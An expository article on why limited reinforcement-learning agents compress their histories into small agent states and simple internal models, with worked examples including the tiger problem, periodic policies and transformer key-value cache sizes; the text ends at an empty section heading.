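# Why limited agents compress: simpler internal models, smaller agent states, and what they cost and gain

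## Histories, agent states and internal models

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly acts on its surroundings and observes what follows. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from experience to act better, as measured by a numerical reward. An agent that runs for a long time receives far more information than it can store or reread. It therefore works from a summary of its past, called the agent state, and an internal model, which it uses to predict observations or rewards. Both are usually much simpler than the agent's surroundings.

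### The agent loop

Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, set out the loop in a very general form. At each time step $t$ the agent takes an action $A_t$, and the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns an observation $O_{t+1}$. The history is the full sequence so far:

$$H_t = (A_0, O_1, A_1, O_2, A_2, O_3, \ldots, A_{t-1}, O_t).$$

Mathematically, the environment is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next observation, given the history and the latest action. The agent's policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action. Reward is a number that the agent computes from the history, the action and the new observation.

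An environment is partially observable when an agent's observations can leave out something that affects what happens next. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) models this as a fixed filter that passes only some of the observable signals to the agent. Partial observability is one reason an agent needs memory, since earlier observations can supply what the latest one omits. An agent also needs memory to learn, because an agent that starts out ignorant of its environment has only its history to learn from.

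A full-history agent conditions every action on its whole history, so it loses none of that information. But the history grows at every step, and so does the time it takes to read. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) point out in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that no fixed amount of computing power, however large, lets an agent consult every past data point at every step. Compressing the history only postpones the problem because, as Lu and colleagues note, even a compressed history needs memory that grows without limit.

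The same constraint shapes current designs. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) sets a fixed limit, in bytes, on what an agent carries forward from its past. A transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) that caches every record cannot stay within such a limit, because its memory grows in proportion to the length of the task.

### One bit at the service station

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) gives a small example of an agent that needs much less than its full history. The agent runs a service station that holds at most one customer. At each step it chooses fast or slow service, then observes whether a customer arrived and whether one left. Each customer pays one dollar on arrival. Fast service costs 50 cents per step and always finishes within the step. Slow service is free and has a 50% chance of finishing in each step.

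With two actions and four possible observations, each step has eight possible entries, so there are $8^t$ histories after $t$ steps. After ten steps there are more than a billion. Some of these histories can never occur (no customer can leave an empty station), but the number still grows exponentially.

The agent replaces the history with one bit that records whether a customer is present. An arrival sets the bit to 1, a departure without an arrival sets it to 0, and otherwise it stays the same. The bit, the action and the new observation are enough to calculate the profit for the step.

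The latest bit is not enough to predict whether a customer will arrive, because two histories can end in the same bit but give different chances of an arrival. In the environment that Dong and colleagues simulated, slow service hurts the station's reputation, and the chance of an arrival depends on the longest service time among the last 12 customers. A new customer is certain to arrive at a vacant station if all 12 took a single step, but the chance falls to about 10 per cent if even one of them took two.

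The loss does no harm here because the best policy is to give fast service at every step, which requires no memory of anyone's service time. That policy earns 50 cents per step, while permanent slow service earns about nine cents by the paper's formula.

Finding the better policy is the hard part. Dong and colleagues compared their learning agent with two baselines that both begin with slow service. The first estimates the arrival rate over a long period and assumes that the rate will stay the same whatever the agent does. Fast service then looks unprofitable, so the agent never tries it. The second occasionally experiments with fast service, but a few quick jobs do not restore a reputation that depends on twelve customers in a row. The experiment loses money, and this agent stays slow too. The learning agent, which keeps an estimate of long-run reward for each combination of bit and action,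 did improve on slow service in simulations averaged over 200 runs. The first baseline's model of demand is a single number, about as simple as a model can be, and it fails because it leaves out the effect of the agent's own choices.

### What an agent state contains

The one bit is only part of what the service-station agent remembers. Its agent state, $X_t$, is everything it retains from its history and can use to choose its next action. A state-update function $f$ computes the next agent state from the present one, the last action and the new observation:

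$$X_{t+1} = f(X_t, A_t, O_{t+1}, U_{t+1}).$$

The last term, $U_{t+1}$, is a random draw, for agents whose updates involve chance. The history affects the agent's actions only through $X_t$.

*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a bounded agent as a finite set of agent states, a starting state, a policy that maps each state to action probabilities, and a state-update function without the random term. The agent state includes parameters, memory and learning rules. Learning therefore needs no separate mechanism, because a change in the agent's behaviour is a move from one agent state to another.

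Requiring the agent to update its state step by step rules out some summaries of a history. Suppose an agent summarizes a series of coin tosses with one bit, the result of the toss before last. After the next toss, that bit should hold the result of what is now the last toss, but the summary does not contain it. The agent therefore has to store two bits, the results of the last two tosses, to keep the summary up to date.

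Lu and colleagues divide the agent state into three parts. The table lists these parts for the service-station agent and for a variant of DQN (deep Q-network), a program that learned to play arcade games from screen images. The variant trains several neural networks side by side and periodically picks one at random to follow.

| Part of the agent state | What it holds | Service-station agent | DQN variant |
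|---|---|---|---|
| Situational state | A summary of the agent's present situation | One bit: customer present or not | The last few screen images |
| Epistemic state | What the agent has learned about its environment | Four estimated values and four visit counts | Network weights and a buffer of recent experience |
| Algorithmic state | Bookkeeping for the agent's own computations | A clock | The index of the network in use |

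Each part corresponds to a different kind of uncertainty. In Tetris, the shape of the next piece is random even to an agent that has mastered the rules. This kind of uncertainty is called "aleatoric", so Dong and colleagues call the situational state the aleatoric state. An agent that does not yet know which game is on the screen has epistemic uncertainty, which experience can remove. Algorithmic uncertainty comes from the agent's own random choices.

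### A learned model is a compressed history

The internal model is part of the epistemic state. It may be a simulator that generates likely observations, or just a table of expected rewards like the one at the service station. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes an agent that its environment simulates, as the physical world contains and runs every real agent. Such an environment always has greater capacity than any agent inside it, so no agent's model can be a complete copy of the environment.

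Everything a learned model contains about its particular environment came from the history, except what the designer built into the starting state, because the state-update function has no other source. Kumar and colleagues describe a classifier, a neural network that assigns labels to inputs, which adjusts its weights after each labelled example and then discards the example. Its agent state consists of the weights and the current input. The weights are the internal model and all that remains of the past examples. Choosing how small a summary to keep is therefore largely the same as choosing how simple a model to learn.

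Coin tossing, which Kumar and colleagues also use as an example, puts numbers on the compression. Suppose an agent tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers, such as the result of one fair toss. *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) explains the general measure, entropy, which for outcomes with probabilities $p(x)$ is

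$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

Lossless compression allows exact reconstruction of the original. Entropy is the smallest average number of bits per symbol that such compression can reach for a long sequence. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, so no lossless code can store 1,000 tosses in fewer than 1,000 bits on average. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per toss, so 1,000 tosses can be compressed to about 470 bits on average.

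The agent could instead keep two counters, one for heads and one for tails. Each needs about 10 bits, since 10 bits can represent any number up to 1,023. This is lossy compression, meaning that the original sequence can't be recovered exactly, because the counters don't record the order of the tosses. But the order doesn't matter for estimating the coin's bias. If the coin lands heads with probability $p$, every sequence of 600 heads and 400 tails has the same probability, $p^{600}(1-p)^{400}$. There are roughly $2^{966}$ such sequences, and an agent should draw the same conclusion about the coin from each of them.

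The agent can also use the counters to predict the next toss. If it initially treats all biases as equally likely, it starts both counts at one, adds one to the relevant count after each toss, and predicts heads with a probability equal to the heads count divided by the sum of both counts. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, that probability is 601/1,002, a little under 60 per cent. The two counts are therefore both a summary of the history and an internal model of the coin.

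Mutual information measures how much can be learned about one quantity by observing another. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026) expresses it as the uncertainty about the first quantity minus the uncertainty that remains after observing the second. If all biases were equally likely beforehand, the mutual information between the 1,000 tosses and the bias is only about 4.4 bits, and the counters preserve all of it.

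This result depends on the coin staying the same. In a second example from Kumar and colleagues, a new coin may replace the old one at any step. Earlier tosses may then have come from a different coin, so their order matters again and plain counts are misleading. The counters also grow, though slowly. Recording a million tosses takes a million bits, while each counter takes about 20. For the same reason, even a running average takes a growing number of bits to store exactly, so an agent with a fixed information capacity (the greatest number of bits about its history that its state can carry) must eventually round.

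The data-processing inequality implies that nothing an agent computes from its history can hold more information about the environment than the history did. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that this way of measuring information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that started with only the rules and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe, and used no human games. Training produced a large network that plays at a superhuman level. On the classical measures, the network contains almost no information beyond those short descriptions, but no practical agent could work out its contents from the rules while choosing a move. Calling a model a compressed history explains where its information came from but omits the value of the computation used to produce it.

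### What "simple" can mean

A simple agent state or model may have few states, have a short description, or take little computation per step. These properties often occur together, but not always, so an argument for one does not necessarily support the others.

Abel and colleagues measure an agent's size by the number of distinct states it can be in. The coin agent is large by that measure, because its counters can take 501,501 different pairs of values over 1,000 tosses. But its update rule fits on one line, and each update is a single addition.

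Description length is the number of bits needed to write a model down in a language fixed beforehand. Its best-known theoretical form is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints an object and halts. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant. An agent with very few states can still have a long description. For example, an agent with one bit of state might receive any of a million different observations, with an arbitrary list specifying which ones flip the bit. This agent has only two states, but its list takes a million bits to write down.

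Computation per step is distinct from both memory and model length. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent could store its entire history but read only a few randomly chosen entries at each step, which would combine unlimited memory with very little computation. A short model can also require a lot of computation. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a short fixed rule, and anyone who applies the rule enough times can predict the grid exactly. Finzi and colleagues note that an observer without time to do this would do better to learn what kinds of objects emerge and how they behave, including gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. A model of those objects can be longer than the rule and still take much less computation to use.

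Compression has four claimed benefits. A smaller state and a simpler model use less memory, computation and energy. They also need less data to learn, a claim that rests partly on regret bounds, which are mathematical limits on the reward an agent forgoes while it learns. Simpler models are supposed to generalise better, meaning that their predictions stay accurate on new data, and to be easier to update when the agent turns out to be wrong or its environment changes.

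## Proofs about what an agent's state must keep

If an agent state has fewer possible values than there are histories, some histories must share a value, and the agent can't tell them apart. Merging histories sometimes loses no reward, and control theorists have studied the conditions for this since the 1960s. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*, proved that an agent state meeting two such conditions loses no reward, and they bounded the loss when it meets them only approximately.

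### Two conditions for a lossless summary

A summary that meets both conditions is an information state. Let $R_{t+1}$ be the reward that follows action $A_t$. First, the summary must predict the expected reward of every action as well as the whole history does:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}\mid H_t,A_t]=\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}\mid X_t,A_t].$$

Second, it must predict its own next value as well as the whole history does:

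$$P(X_{t+1}\mid H_t,A_t)=P(X_{t+1}\mid X_t,A_t).$$

Neither condition is enough by itself. A state that never changes predicts its own next value perfectly but is useless. An agent that has forgotten a door code can still predict its reward at every step until it reaches the door, because the reward is zero until then whatever the code was.

Together, the conditions let an agent work out the best action for each value of the summary and ignore the history behind it. The proof works backwards from the end of the task. The value of a point in the task is the greatest total reward that an agent can expect from then on. At the last step, the value is the expected reward of the best action, which by the first condition is the same for all histories that share a summary. One step earlier, an action is worth its expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next step. By the first condition,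 the expected immediate reward depends only on the current summary and the action. The value of the next step depends only on the next summary, and by the second condition the current summary and the action determine the probabilities of each next summary. The same argument applies to every earlier step, back to the start.

Many tasks have no last step. The usual device is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward $n$ steps ahead count for $\gamma^n$ of its face value. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10 in total. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give the corresponding result for such tasks. If $r(x,a)$ is the expected reward of action $a$ in state $x$, the agent solves

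$$V(x)=\max_a\Big[r(x,a)+\gamma\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,a)\,V(x')\Big]$$

and takes the action that achieves the maximum. No full-history agent can do better.

The second condition can be hard to check directly, so people often check a stronger pair of conditions. The first is that a state-update function can compute the summary step by step, and the other is that the summary predicts the next observation as well as the history does. Together they imply the second condition, because the next summary is then a fixed function of the current summary, the action and the next observation, and the agent already has the right probabilities for that observation.

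But the pair requires more than an agent needs. For example, a robot working in a room where a television is showing a film would have to keep track of the plot, because predicting its next observation includes predicting the next frame. If nothing on the screen affects the robot's reward or its work, a summary that leaves out the television is still an information state.

### Counting growls

The tiger problem is a standard example that Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra described in 1998. A tiger is behind either the left or the right door, with equal probability. The agent gets a reward of −100 for opening the tiger's door and 10 for opening the other. It can also listen, for a reward of −1, and it then hears a growl from the correct side with probability 0.85.

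Suppose that the agent has heard $m$ growls from the left and $n$ from the right. If the tiger is on the left, the probability of that exact sequence is $0.85^m\,0.15^n$. If it is on the right, the probability is $0.15^m\,0.85^n$. The ratio of the two is $(0.85/0.15)^{m-n}$, so only the difference $k=m-n$ matters:

$$P(\text{tiger on the left}\mid H_t)=\frac{1}{1+(0.15/0.85)^k}.$$

| $k$ | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Probability that the next growl comes from the left | Expected reward for opening the right door |
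|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.745 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.829 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.846 | 9.4 |

The number $k$ passes every test above. It goes up or down by one with each growl, it predicts the next growl, and it gives the expected reward for opening either door. After ten listens there are 1,024 possible sequences of growls but only 11 possible values of $k$.

Planning with $k$ is easy. If the problem ends when a door opens and rewards are not discounted, the best plan is to listen until one side leads by three growls and then open the other door. At a lead of two, opening that door has an expected reward of 6.7, while listening again has about 7.8. At a lead of three, opening gives 9.4 and listening again only about 8.6. From the start, the plan earns about 5.2 on average. Under this plan $k$ takes only the seven values from −3 to 3, which fit in three bits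 however long the agent listens.

The probability that the tiger is on the left is an example of a belief state, which is the probability distribution over the environment's hidden states given the history. The hidden state here is the tiger's position. An environment whose hidden state determines the chances of what comes next is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The belief state is always an information state in a POMDP, and most classical planning methods use it.

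The belief state has two drawbacks for a limited agent. First, computing it requires a correct model of the environment. An agent that doesn't know how good its hearing is can't rely on $k$, because 12 growls against 10 gives the same $k$ as two against none, but only the first record suggests poor hearing. Second, storing a belief state exactly can take unlimited memory. Kara, Bayraktar and Yüksel (2025), in *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMPDs with Continuous Spaces*, note that the set of possible belief states is uncountable even when the environment has finitely many hidden states, actions and observations. The time that exact planning algorithms need also grows exponentially with the number of hidden states in the worst case.

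Sometimes a different information state avoids both problems. In an example Subramanian and colleagues take from the maintenance literature, a machine wears out in stages, but its operator can see its condition only by stopping it for an inspection. The belief state would be a probability for each stage of wear. The operator can instead keep the machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and the number of steps since then. Updating that pair requires no knowledge of how fast the machine wears, so a learning agent can use it from the start.

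### Why step-by-step updating takes extra memory

In the coin example, an agent had to store two tosses to report the toss before last. The longer the delay, the more it has to store. If an agent receives one bit at each step and must always report the bit it received five steps ago, the agent state must hold six bits, even though each report is a single bit.

To see why, take two agents whose latest six observations differ, for example in the observation from two steps ago. Both must report that observation three steps from now. If they were in the same agent state now and received the same observations from then on, they would give the same report, and one of them would be wrong. So each of the $2^6=64$ possible sequences needs its own agent state, and distinguishing 64 states takes six bits. With a delay of 100 steps, the state needs 101 bits, although each report is still one bit. An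 agent that kept its full history would only have to look up one entry for each report.

The same thing happens when the environment's next state depends on earlier states as well as the present one. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) considers systems where this dependence goes back $k$ states before the present one. Even an agent that sees each state perfectly has to keep the last $k+1$ of them. Delays in observation have a similar effect. An operator who steers a rover using pictures that arrive several steps late can plan without loss, as long as they remember every command sent since the latest picture was taken.

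### Summaries made of predictions

A belief state describes something the agent never observes. Predictive state representations, which Littman, Sutton and Singh introduced in 2002, replace the belief state with predictions about things the agent can observe. A test is a sequence of future actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. The state is a short list of these predictions, chosen so that the agent can compute the prediction for any other test from them. For an environment with $n$ hidden states, the list never needs more than $n$ predictions.

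For an agent that is listening for the tiger, one prediction is enough. Let $q$ be the probability that the next growl comes from the left. At the start it is 0.5. If the next growl does come from the left, the new prediction is

$$q' = 1-\frac{0.1275}{q},$$

and if it comes from the right, $q'=0.1275/(1-q)$. Two left growls in a row take $q$ from 0.5 to 0.745 and then to 0.829, as in the table. The constant is $0.85\times0.15$, the probability that the first of two listens gives a left growl and the second a right one. An agent could estimate it by counting how often that happens. Nothing in the update mentions a tiger, yet $q$ carries the same information as the belief state, since the belief is $(q-0.15)/0.7$.

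Subramanian and colleagues point out that a predictive state representation differs from an information state in two ways. It has to predict observations but not necessarily rewards, and its definition refers to the entire future. The two conditions for an information state refer only to the next step, which makes them easier to test and to use as training targets.

The causal states of a process form its smallest lossless predictive summary. They come from computational mechanics, a field in which physicists measure how much structure a process has. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that can happen afterwards. A summary that merged histories from different causal states would get some prediction wrong, so no lossless summary can have fewer states. The original definition covers processes that an observer watches but does not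 act on.

Under this definition, the growls have infinitely many causal states, because every value of $k$ gives a slightly different probability for the next growl. This is true even though the tiger has only two possible positions. An agent with finite memory therefore can't keep predicting the growls exactly forever. But it can make optimal decisions with three bits of memory, because an agent that opens a door at a lead of three needs only seven values of $k$ and gives up no reward.

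### Keeping the model, the values or only the policy

If reward is what matters, an agent can merge more histories than lossless prediction allows. Li, Walsh and Littman describe how much merging is possible in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006). Their definitions assume the agent can see the environment's state, but they also apply to histories if each history is treated as a state. Each row of the table allows at least as much merging as the row above it.

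| What the abstraction preserves | What two merged situations must have in common |
|---|---|
| The model | The expected reward of each action, and the probability of moving to each merged group |
| Values under every policy | The value of each action, whichever policy the agent follows afterwards |
| Optimal action values | The value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards |
| The best action and its value | One action that is best in both, with the same value |
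| The best action | One action that is best in both |

The first row amounts to the two conditions for an information state. The third row already allows mergers that would make a model's predictions wrong. If $\gamma=0.9$, a corridor that gives a reward of 9 now has the same value as one that gives 10 at the next step, so an agent may merge them despite the difference in timing. In that row the state's distortion, the largest difference in optimal action value between histories it merges, is zero.

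Li, Walsh and Littman proved that planning on the merged states gives an optimal policy in the first four rows. In the last row, the best policy can still be written as a rule on the merged states, but planning may fail to find it. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for entering room A and nothing for entering room B. Pressing a button is the best action in both rooms, and it earns 10 points in A and 1 in B. An abstraction that preserves only the best action may merge the two rooms. In the merged model, both doors lead to the same place, but entering through A's door loses a point, so the agent chooses B and earns 1 point instead of the 9 it would have netted in A.

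Learning has similar problems, starting slightly earlier in the table. Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimated value for each combination of state and action. After every step, it moves the estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. Li, Walsh and Littman showed that Q-learning reaches the right values in the first three rows. In the fourth, it may never settle unless the agent explores according to a fixed rule. In the fifth, it can settle on a bad policy even if the agent follows such a rule.

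The one-bit service-station agent belongs near the bottom of this table. Its bit preserves only the best action, which is always fast service, and not the model or the values. Its state is therefore good enough to act on, but these theorems don't guarantee that the agent will learn to act well.

### How much small errors can cost

Few learned summaries meet the two conditions exactly. An approximate information state is a summary with a model that predicts the expected reward to within an error $\varepsilon$ and the summary's next value to within an error $\delta$. The simplest of several measures of $\delta$ is the largest gap between the true and predicted probability of any event, such as the summary's next value being one of three particular values.

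Suppose that an agent plans with this model as though it were exact. If the errors never exceed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the bound that Sinha and Mahajan give for tasks without end is

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\big[\varepsilon+\gamma\,\delta\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min})\big].$$

The loss is how much less total discounted reward the agent gets than the best full-history agent. $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest values that the agent's own model assigns to any state.

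An error in predicting the next state matters only as much as states differ in value, so the formula multiplies $\delta$ by the range of values. Errors occur at every step, and adding them up with discounting gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. The factor of 2 arises because the agent may both overrate the action it chooses and underrate the one it should have chosen.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values can differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. In this worst case, if both errors are 0.01, the bound simplifies to $0.02/(1-\gamma)^2$. A task with discount factor $\gamma$ has an effective horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, since rewards much further away have little effect on the value.

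| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Greatest possible total reward | Bound on the loss with errors of 0.01 | Errors at which the bound becomes vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 10 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 100 | 200 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.0005 |

Over the short horizon, the agent is guaranteed to come within 2 of the best possible total. Over 100 steps, the bound allows a loss of 200 in a task where no agent can earn more than 100, so it rules nothing out. An agent with a horizon ten times as long needs a model ten times as accurate to get a guarantee covering the same fraction of its reward. The version Subramanian and colleagues prove for tasks with a last step behaves similarly. With errors of 0.01, it allows a loss of 0.30 out of 5 in a five-step task and 101 out of 100 in a 100-step task.

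The worst case assumes that one bad state can ruin everything that follows. In many tasks an agent can recover from bad luck or a mistake. If the best and worst states differ in value by only 2, the bound for $\gamma=0.99$ falls from 200 to about 6. The designer can check this range using the agent's own model.

Even so, the bound can be far too pessimistic, because $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ cover the worst possible history, however rare. For example, suppose a tiger agent keeps listening with a counter that stops at 3. After ten growls from the left and then three from the right, the counter is at 0, but the true difference is 7. The agent gives the next growl an even chance of coming from the left, when the true probability is about 0.85. So $\delta$ is at least 0.35, which makes the bound useless at every horizon in the table. Yet if the tiger is on the left, the chance of three wrong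 growls in a row is only about one in 300.

The service station is a more extreme case. Because the bit leaves out the station's reputation, any single estimate of the expected income at a vacant station can be off by about 45 cents per step. With $\gamma=0.9$, the bound allows a loss of 9 dollars from that error alone, even though the best policy earns only 5 dollars in total and using the bit loses nothing. So a vacuous bound is not evidence that a small state does harm.

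An agent can also be trained to reduce the two errors, because it can estimate both from its own experience. Sinha and Mahajan review work that adds them to the training objective of recurrent networks, which carry a learned agent state from step to step. In tests on small grid-world puzzles, this clearly improved learning on the larger and more complicated ones. It made no measurable difference to a method in which part of the learner could see the simulator's true state during training.

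### Keeping only recent observations

The simplest way to limit an agent's state is to keep a window of the latest observations and actions. A window is easy to update and requires no model, but it generally fails the conditions for an information state, because events before the window may still matter.

How much an agent loses by dropping information depends on whether later observations make up for it. Two observers may start with different beliefs about the hidden state and then see the same observations. If their beliefs converge over time, the environment has a property called filter stability, and their initial beliefs stop mattering. Kara and colleagues prove that policies based on a window of recent history are close to optimal when beliefs converge fast enough, under further assumptions about how observations depend on the hidden state. Their result extends earlier work to observations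 that vary continuously, such as sensor readings.

A T-shaped maze shows what happens when the property is missing. A sign at the entrance indicates whether the agent should turn up or down at the far end of a corridor of $2n$ identical cells, and nothing in the corridor repeats the message. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) shows that an agent whose state is a window of recent steps must keep more than $2n$ of them to reach the goal. In a corridor of 100 cells, it must keep more than 100 observations and actions to preserve one bit. A state-update function that stores the sign and ignores the corridor would need only that bit.

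The same paper quantifies the loss in another example, where the window holds only the latest observation. The environment is an endless row of cells, and the agent starts in cell 1. In most cells, action 1 earns a reward of 1 and moves the agent one cell to the right. In cells 2, 4, 7, 11, 16 and so on, with each gap one larger than the last, action 0 has this effect instead. The wrong action earns a reward of -1 and sends the agent back to cell 1. The agent sees only its cell's colour, which is one of two.

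A full-history agent knows what it has done, so it can count its steps and always knows which cell it is in. It never makes a mistake and earns $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma=0.9$. An agent whose state is the latest colour has only four fixed rules to choose from, since it must pick one of two actions for each of two colours. The best of them earns

$$\frac{1+\gamma-\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^3}\approx 4.02.$$

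This is the value of the rewards 1, 1 and −1 repeated forever, which the agent gets by making two correct moves and then a mistake that sends it back to the start.

### Using a clock or a coin toss in place of memory

The agent that sees only colours can do better without remembering any of them if it changes its rule from one step to the next. It can then play the correct sequence of actions and earn the full 10. Nothing in this environment is random, so the time step determines which cell the agent is in.

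Suppose an agent moves between two rooms that look the same. In the first room, pressing a red button earns 1 and moves the agent to the second. In the second room, pressing a blue button earns 1 and moves the agent back. The wrong button does nothing. An agent without memory that starts in the first room and always presses red earns 1 and is then stuck. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin at each step, it presses the right button half the time and earns an average discounted total of 5 at $\gamma=0.9$. An agent that remembers which button it pressed last can alternate between red and blue and earn 10.

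Varying the rule, by schedule or at random, doesn't help an agent whose state is an information state, because some fixed rule without randomness is already as good as any other. With a poorer state, the agent can't tell some situations apart, so a fixed rule without randomness makes it act the same way in all of them. Varying the rule lets it act differently. Sinha and Mahajan compare the problem to coordinating a team whose members have different information, since at each step the agent may have forgotten what it knew earlier.

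Once the rule can change over time, randomness adds nothing. If everything in a random schedule is held fixed except one step, the expected total reward is an average of what each definite choice at that step would give, weighted by the probability of each choice, so the best definite choice does at least as well. The designer can therefore replace the randomness one step at a time without lowering the expected reward. This argument fails for a fixed random rule because the same probabilities apply at every step. In the two rooms, making the agent more likely to press red where red is right also makes it more likely to press red where red is wrong.

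Randomness helps a fixed rule more in some cases than in others. Sinha and Mahajan give an example with three hidden states and no observations, where the best fixed rule chooses one of two actions with a probability of about 0.39 and beats both definite rules. In their simulations of the row of coloured cells, randomising gave essentially no improvement on 4.02.

A schedule that never repeats takes unlimited memory to store or a clock that never stops counting. Sinha and colleagues therefore study periodic policies, which repeat after a fixed number of steps, called the period. For the coloured cells at $\gamma=0.9$ they searched all definite policies with periods up to ten:

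| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best total reward | 4.02 | 4.02 | 7.48 | 6.18 | 8.81 | 7.48 | 9.34 | 8.49 | 9.61 | 8.81 |

A policy with period 3 closes more than half the gap to 10, and its total equals the value of making five correct moves before each mistake. With period 9, the total equals the value of making 17 correct moves before each mistake. A longer period isn't always better, since period 4 does worse than period 3. But a policy with period 3 also repeats every six steps, so the best policy with period 6 is always at least as good as the best with period 3.

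Sinha and colleagues regard a changing rule as fundamentally different from added memory. Their example is the T-maze, where a policy of period 3 reaches the goal however long the corridor is. The agent can use timing to keep track of which sign it saw. If one of the two signs sends it on a short detour, it reaches the junction at a different phase of the clock. But the clock is part of the agent state, and a clock with nine phases takes four bits. The comparison between 9.61 and 4.02 is therefore between a larger state and a smaller one, and it shows that a few bits of timing can help a great deal.

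To learn such a policy, Sinha and colleagues modify Q-learning to keep a separate table of estimated values for each phase of the clock. At each step, the agent updates the current phase's table, using the next phase's table to estimate the value of what follows. They prove that the estimates converge if the agent explores by a fixed periodic rule and keeps visiting every combination of phase, state and action.

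The estimates converge to different values depending on how the agent explores. When one agent state covers several hidden situations, its estimated value is an average over them, weighted by how often each came up during exploration. Sinha and colleagues tested this in an environment with six hidden states and two observations, where the agent state was the latest observation. The best policy with period 2 earns 6.793 and the best fixed policy earns 2.633. With one exploration rule, the periodic method found the policy that earns 6.793. With two others, it found policies that earn only 1.064 and 0.532. Ordinary Q-learning did better than 0.532 with two of the three exploration rules tried with it. Sinha and colleagues say that nobody yet knows what makes a good exploration rule for the periodic method.

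An agent with a longer period also stores more tables, one per phase, and updates each table only once per cycle. With a period of 9, it needs nine times as much storage for its estimates as with a period of 1, and more experience before they settle.

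## Limits of memory, computation and energy

In the proofs above, extra memory never lowers the best reward an agent can reach, because the agent can ignore any history it doesn't need. The case for a small agent state must therefore rest on resources that those proofs leave out, starting with the computation needed to reread a history.

### Rereading compared with updating

Suppose that reading one entry takes one unit of work. A full-history agent reads $t$ entries at step $t$, so over $T$ steps it does

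$$1+2+\cdots+T=\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

units of work. An agent whose state always has $m$ entries does $mT$ units, even if it reads its whole state at every step. Doubling the length of the task doubles the second agent's work but roughly quadruples the first agent's.

A fixed state saves work only on tasks that are long compared with the size of the state. With a state of 1,000 entries, the fixed-state agent does about twice as much work as the full-history agent over 1,000 steps. The two break even at about 2,000 steps, and over a million steps the full-history agent does 500 times as much work.

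### The memory a language model needs

For each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer of a transformer computes lists of numbers called keys and values. To produce the next token, the model compares the latest token with the earlier keys and uses the results to weight the earlier values. Storing the keys and values in a cache saves the model from recomputing them. But the model still has to read the whole cache for each new token, so the total amount of data it reads while producing $T$ tokens grows as $T^2$.

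The machine-learning writer Raschka, in *kv cache calculations*, gives the size of the cache for one layer. For the whole model, the number of bytes per token is

$$2\times\text{layers}\times\text{key-value heads}\times\text{head dimension}\times\text{bytes per number}.$$

The 2 is there because each key has a matching value. A head is a part of a layer that makes its own comparisons, and the head dimension is the length of each key.

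MiniMax M2.5 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, dates its release to 12 February 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 62 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128. At two bytes per number, each token adds

$$2\times62\times8\times128\times2=253{,}952\ \text{bytes}.$$

The model's configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, sets the longest context at 196,608 tokens. The formula gives about 254 gigabytes per million tokens, so a full context needs about 50 gigabytes. *MiniMax M2.5*, a set-up guide for running the model with the program vLLM, recommends close to that, about 240 gigabytes per million tokens. The guide allows about 220 gigabytes for the model's weights, so between four and five full contexts take up as much memory as the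 weights.

The cache takes up about 85,000 times as much memory as the text it represents, since three bytes are enough to identify a token. The extra memory makes the model faster because the cache holds the history in a form the model can use immediately.

Designers have several ways to shrink the cache. In M2.5, 48 query heads, which make the comparisons, share the 8 key-value heads. If each query head had its own keys and values, a full context would need about 300 gigabytes. Another of Raschka's examples, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, has 39 layers that cache only a window of recent tokens and nine that cache every token. Each token initially adds 217.5 kibibytes (a kibibyte is 1,024 bytes). Once the windows are full, only the cache for the other nine layers grows, by 22.5 kibibytes per token. This is about a tenth of the original rate, but a long enough task will still exceed any fixed memory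 limit.

### Average reward under a limit on computation

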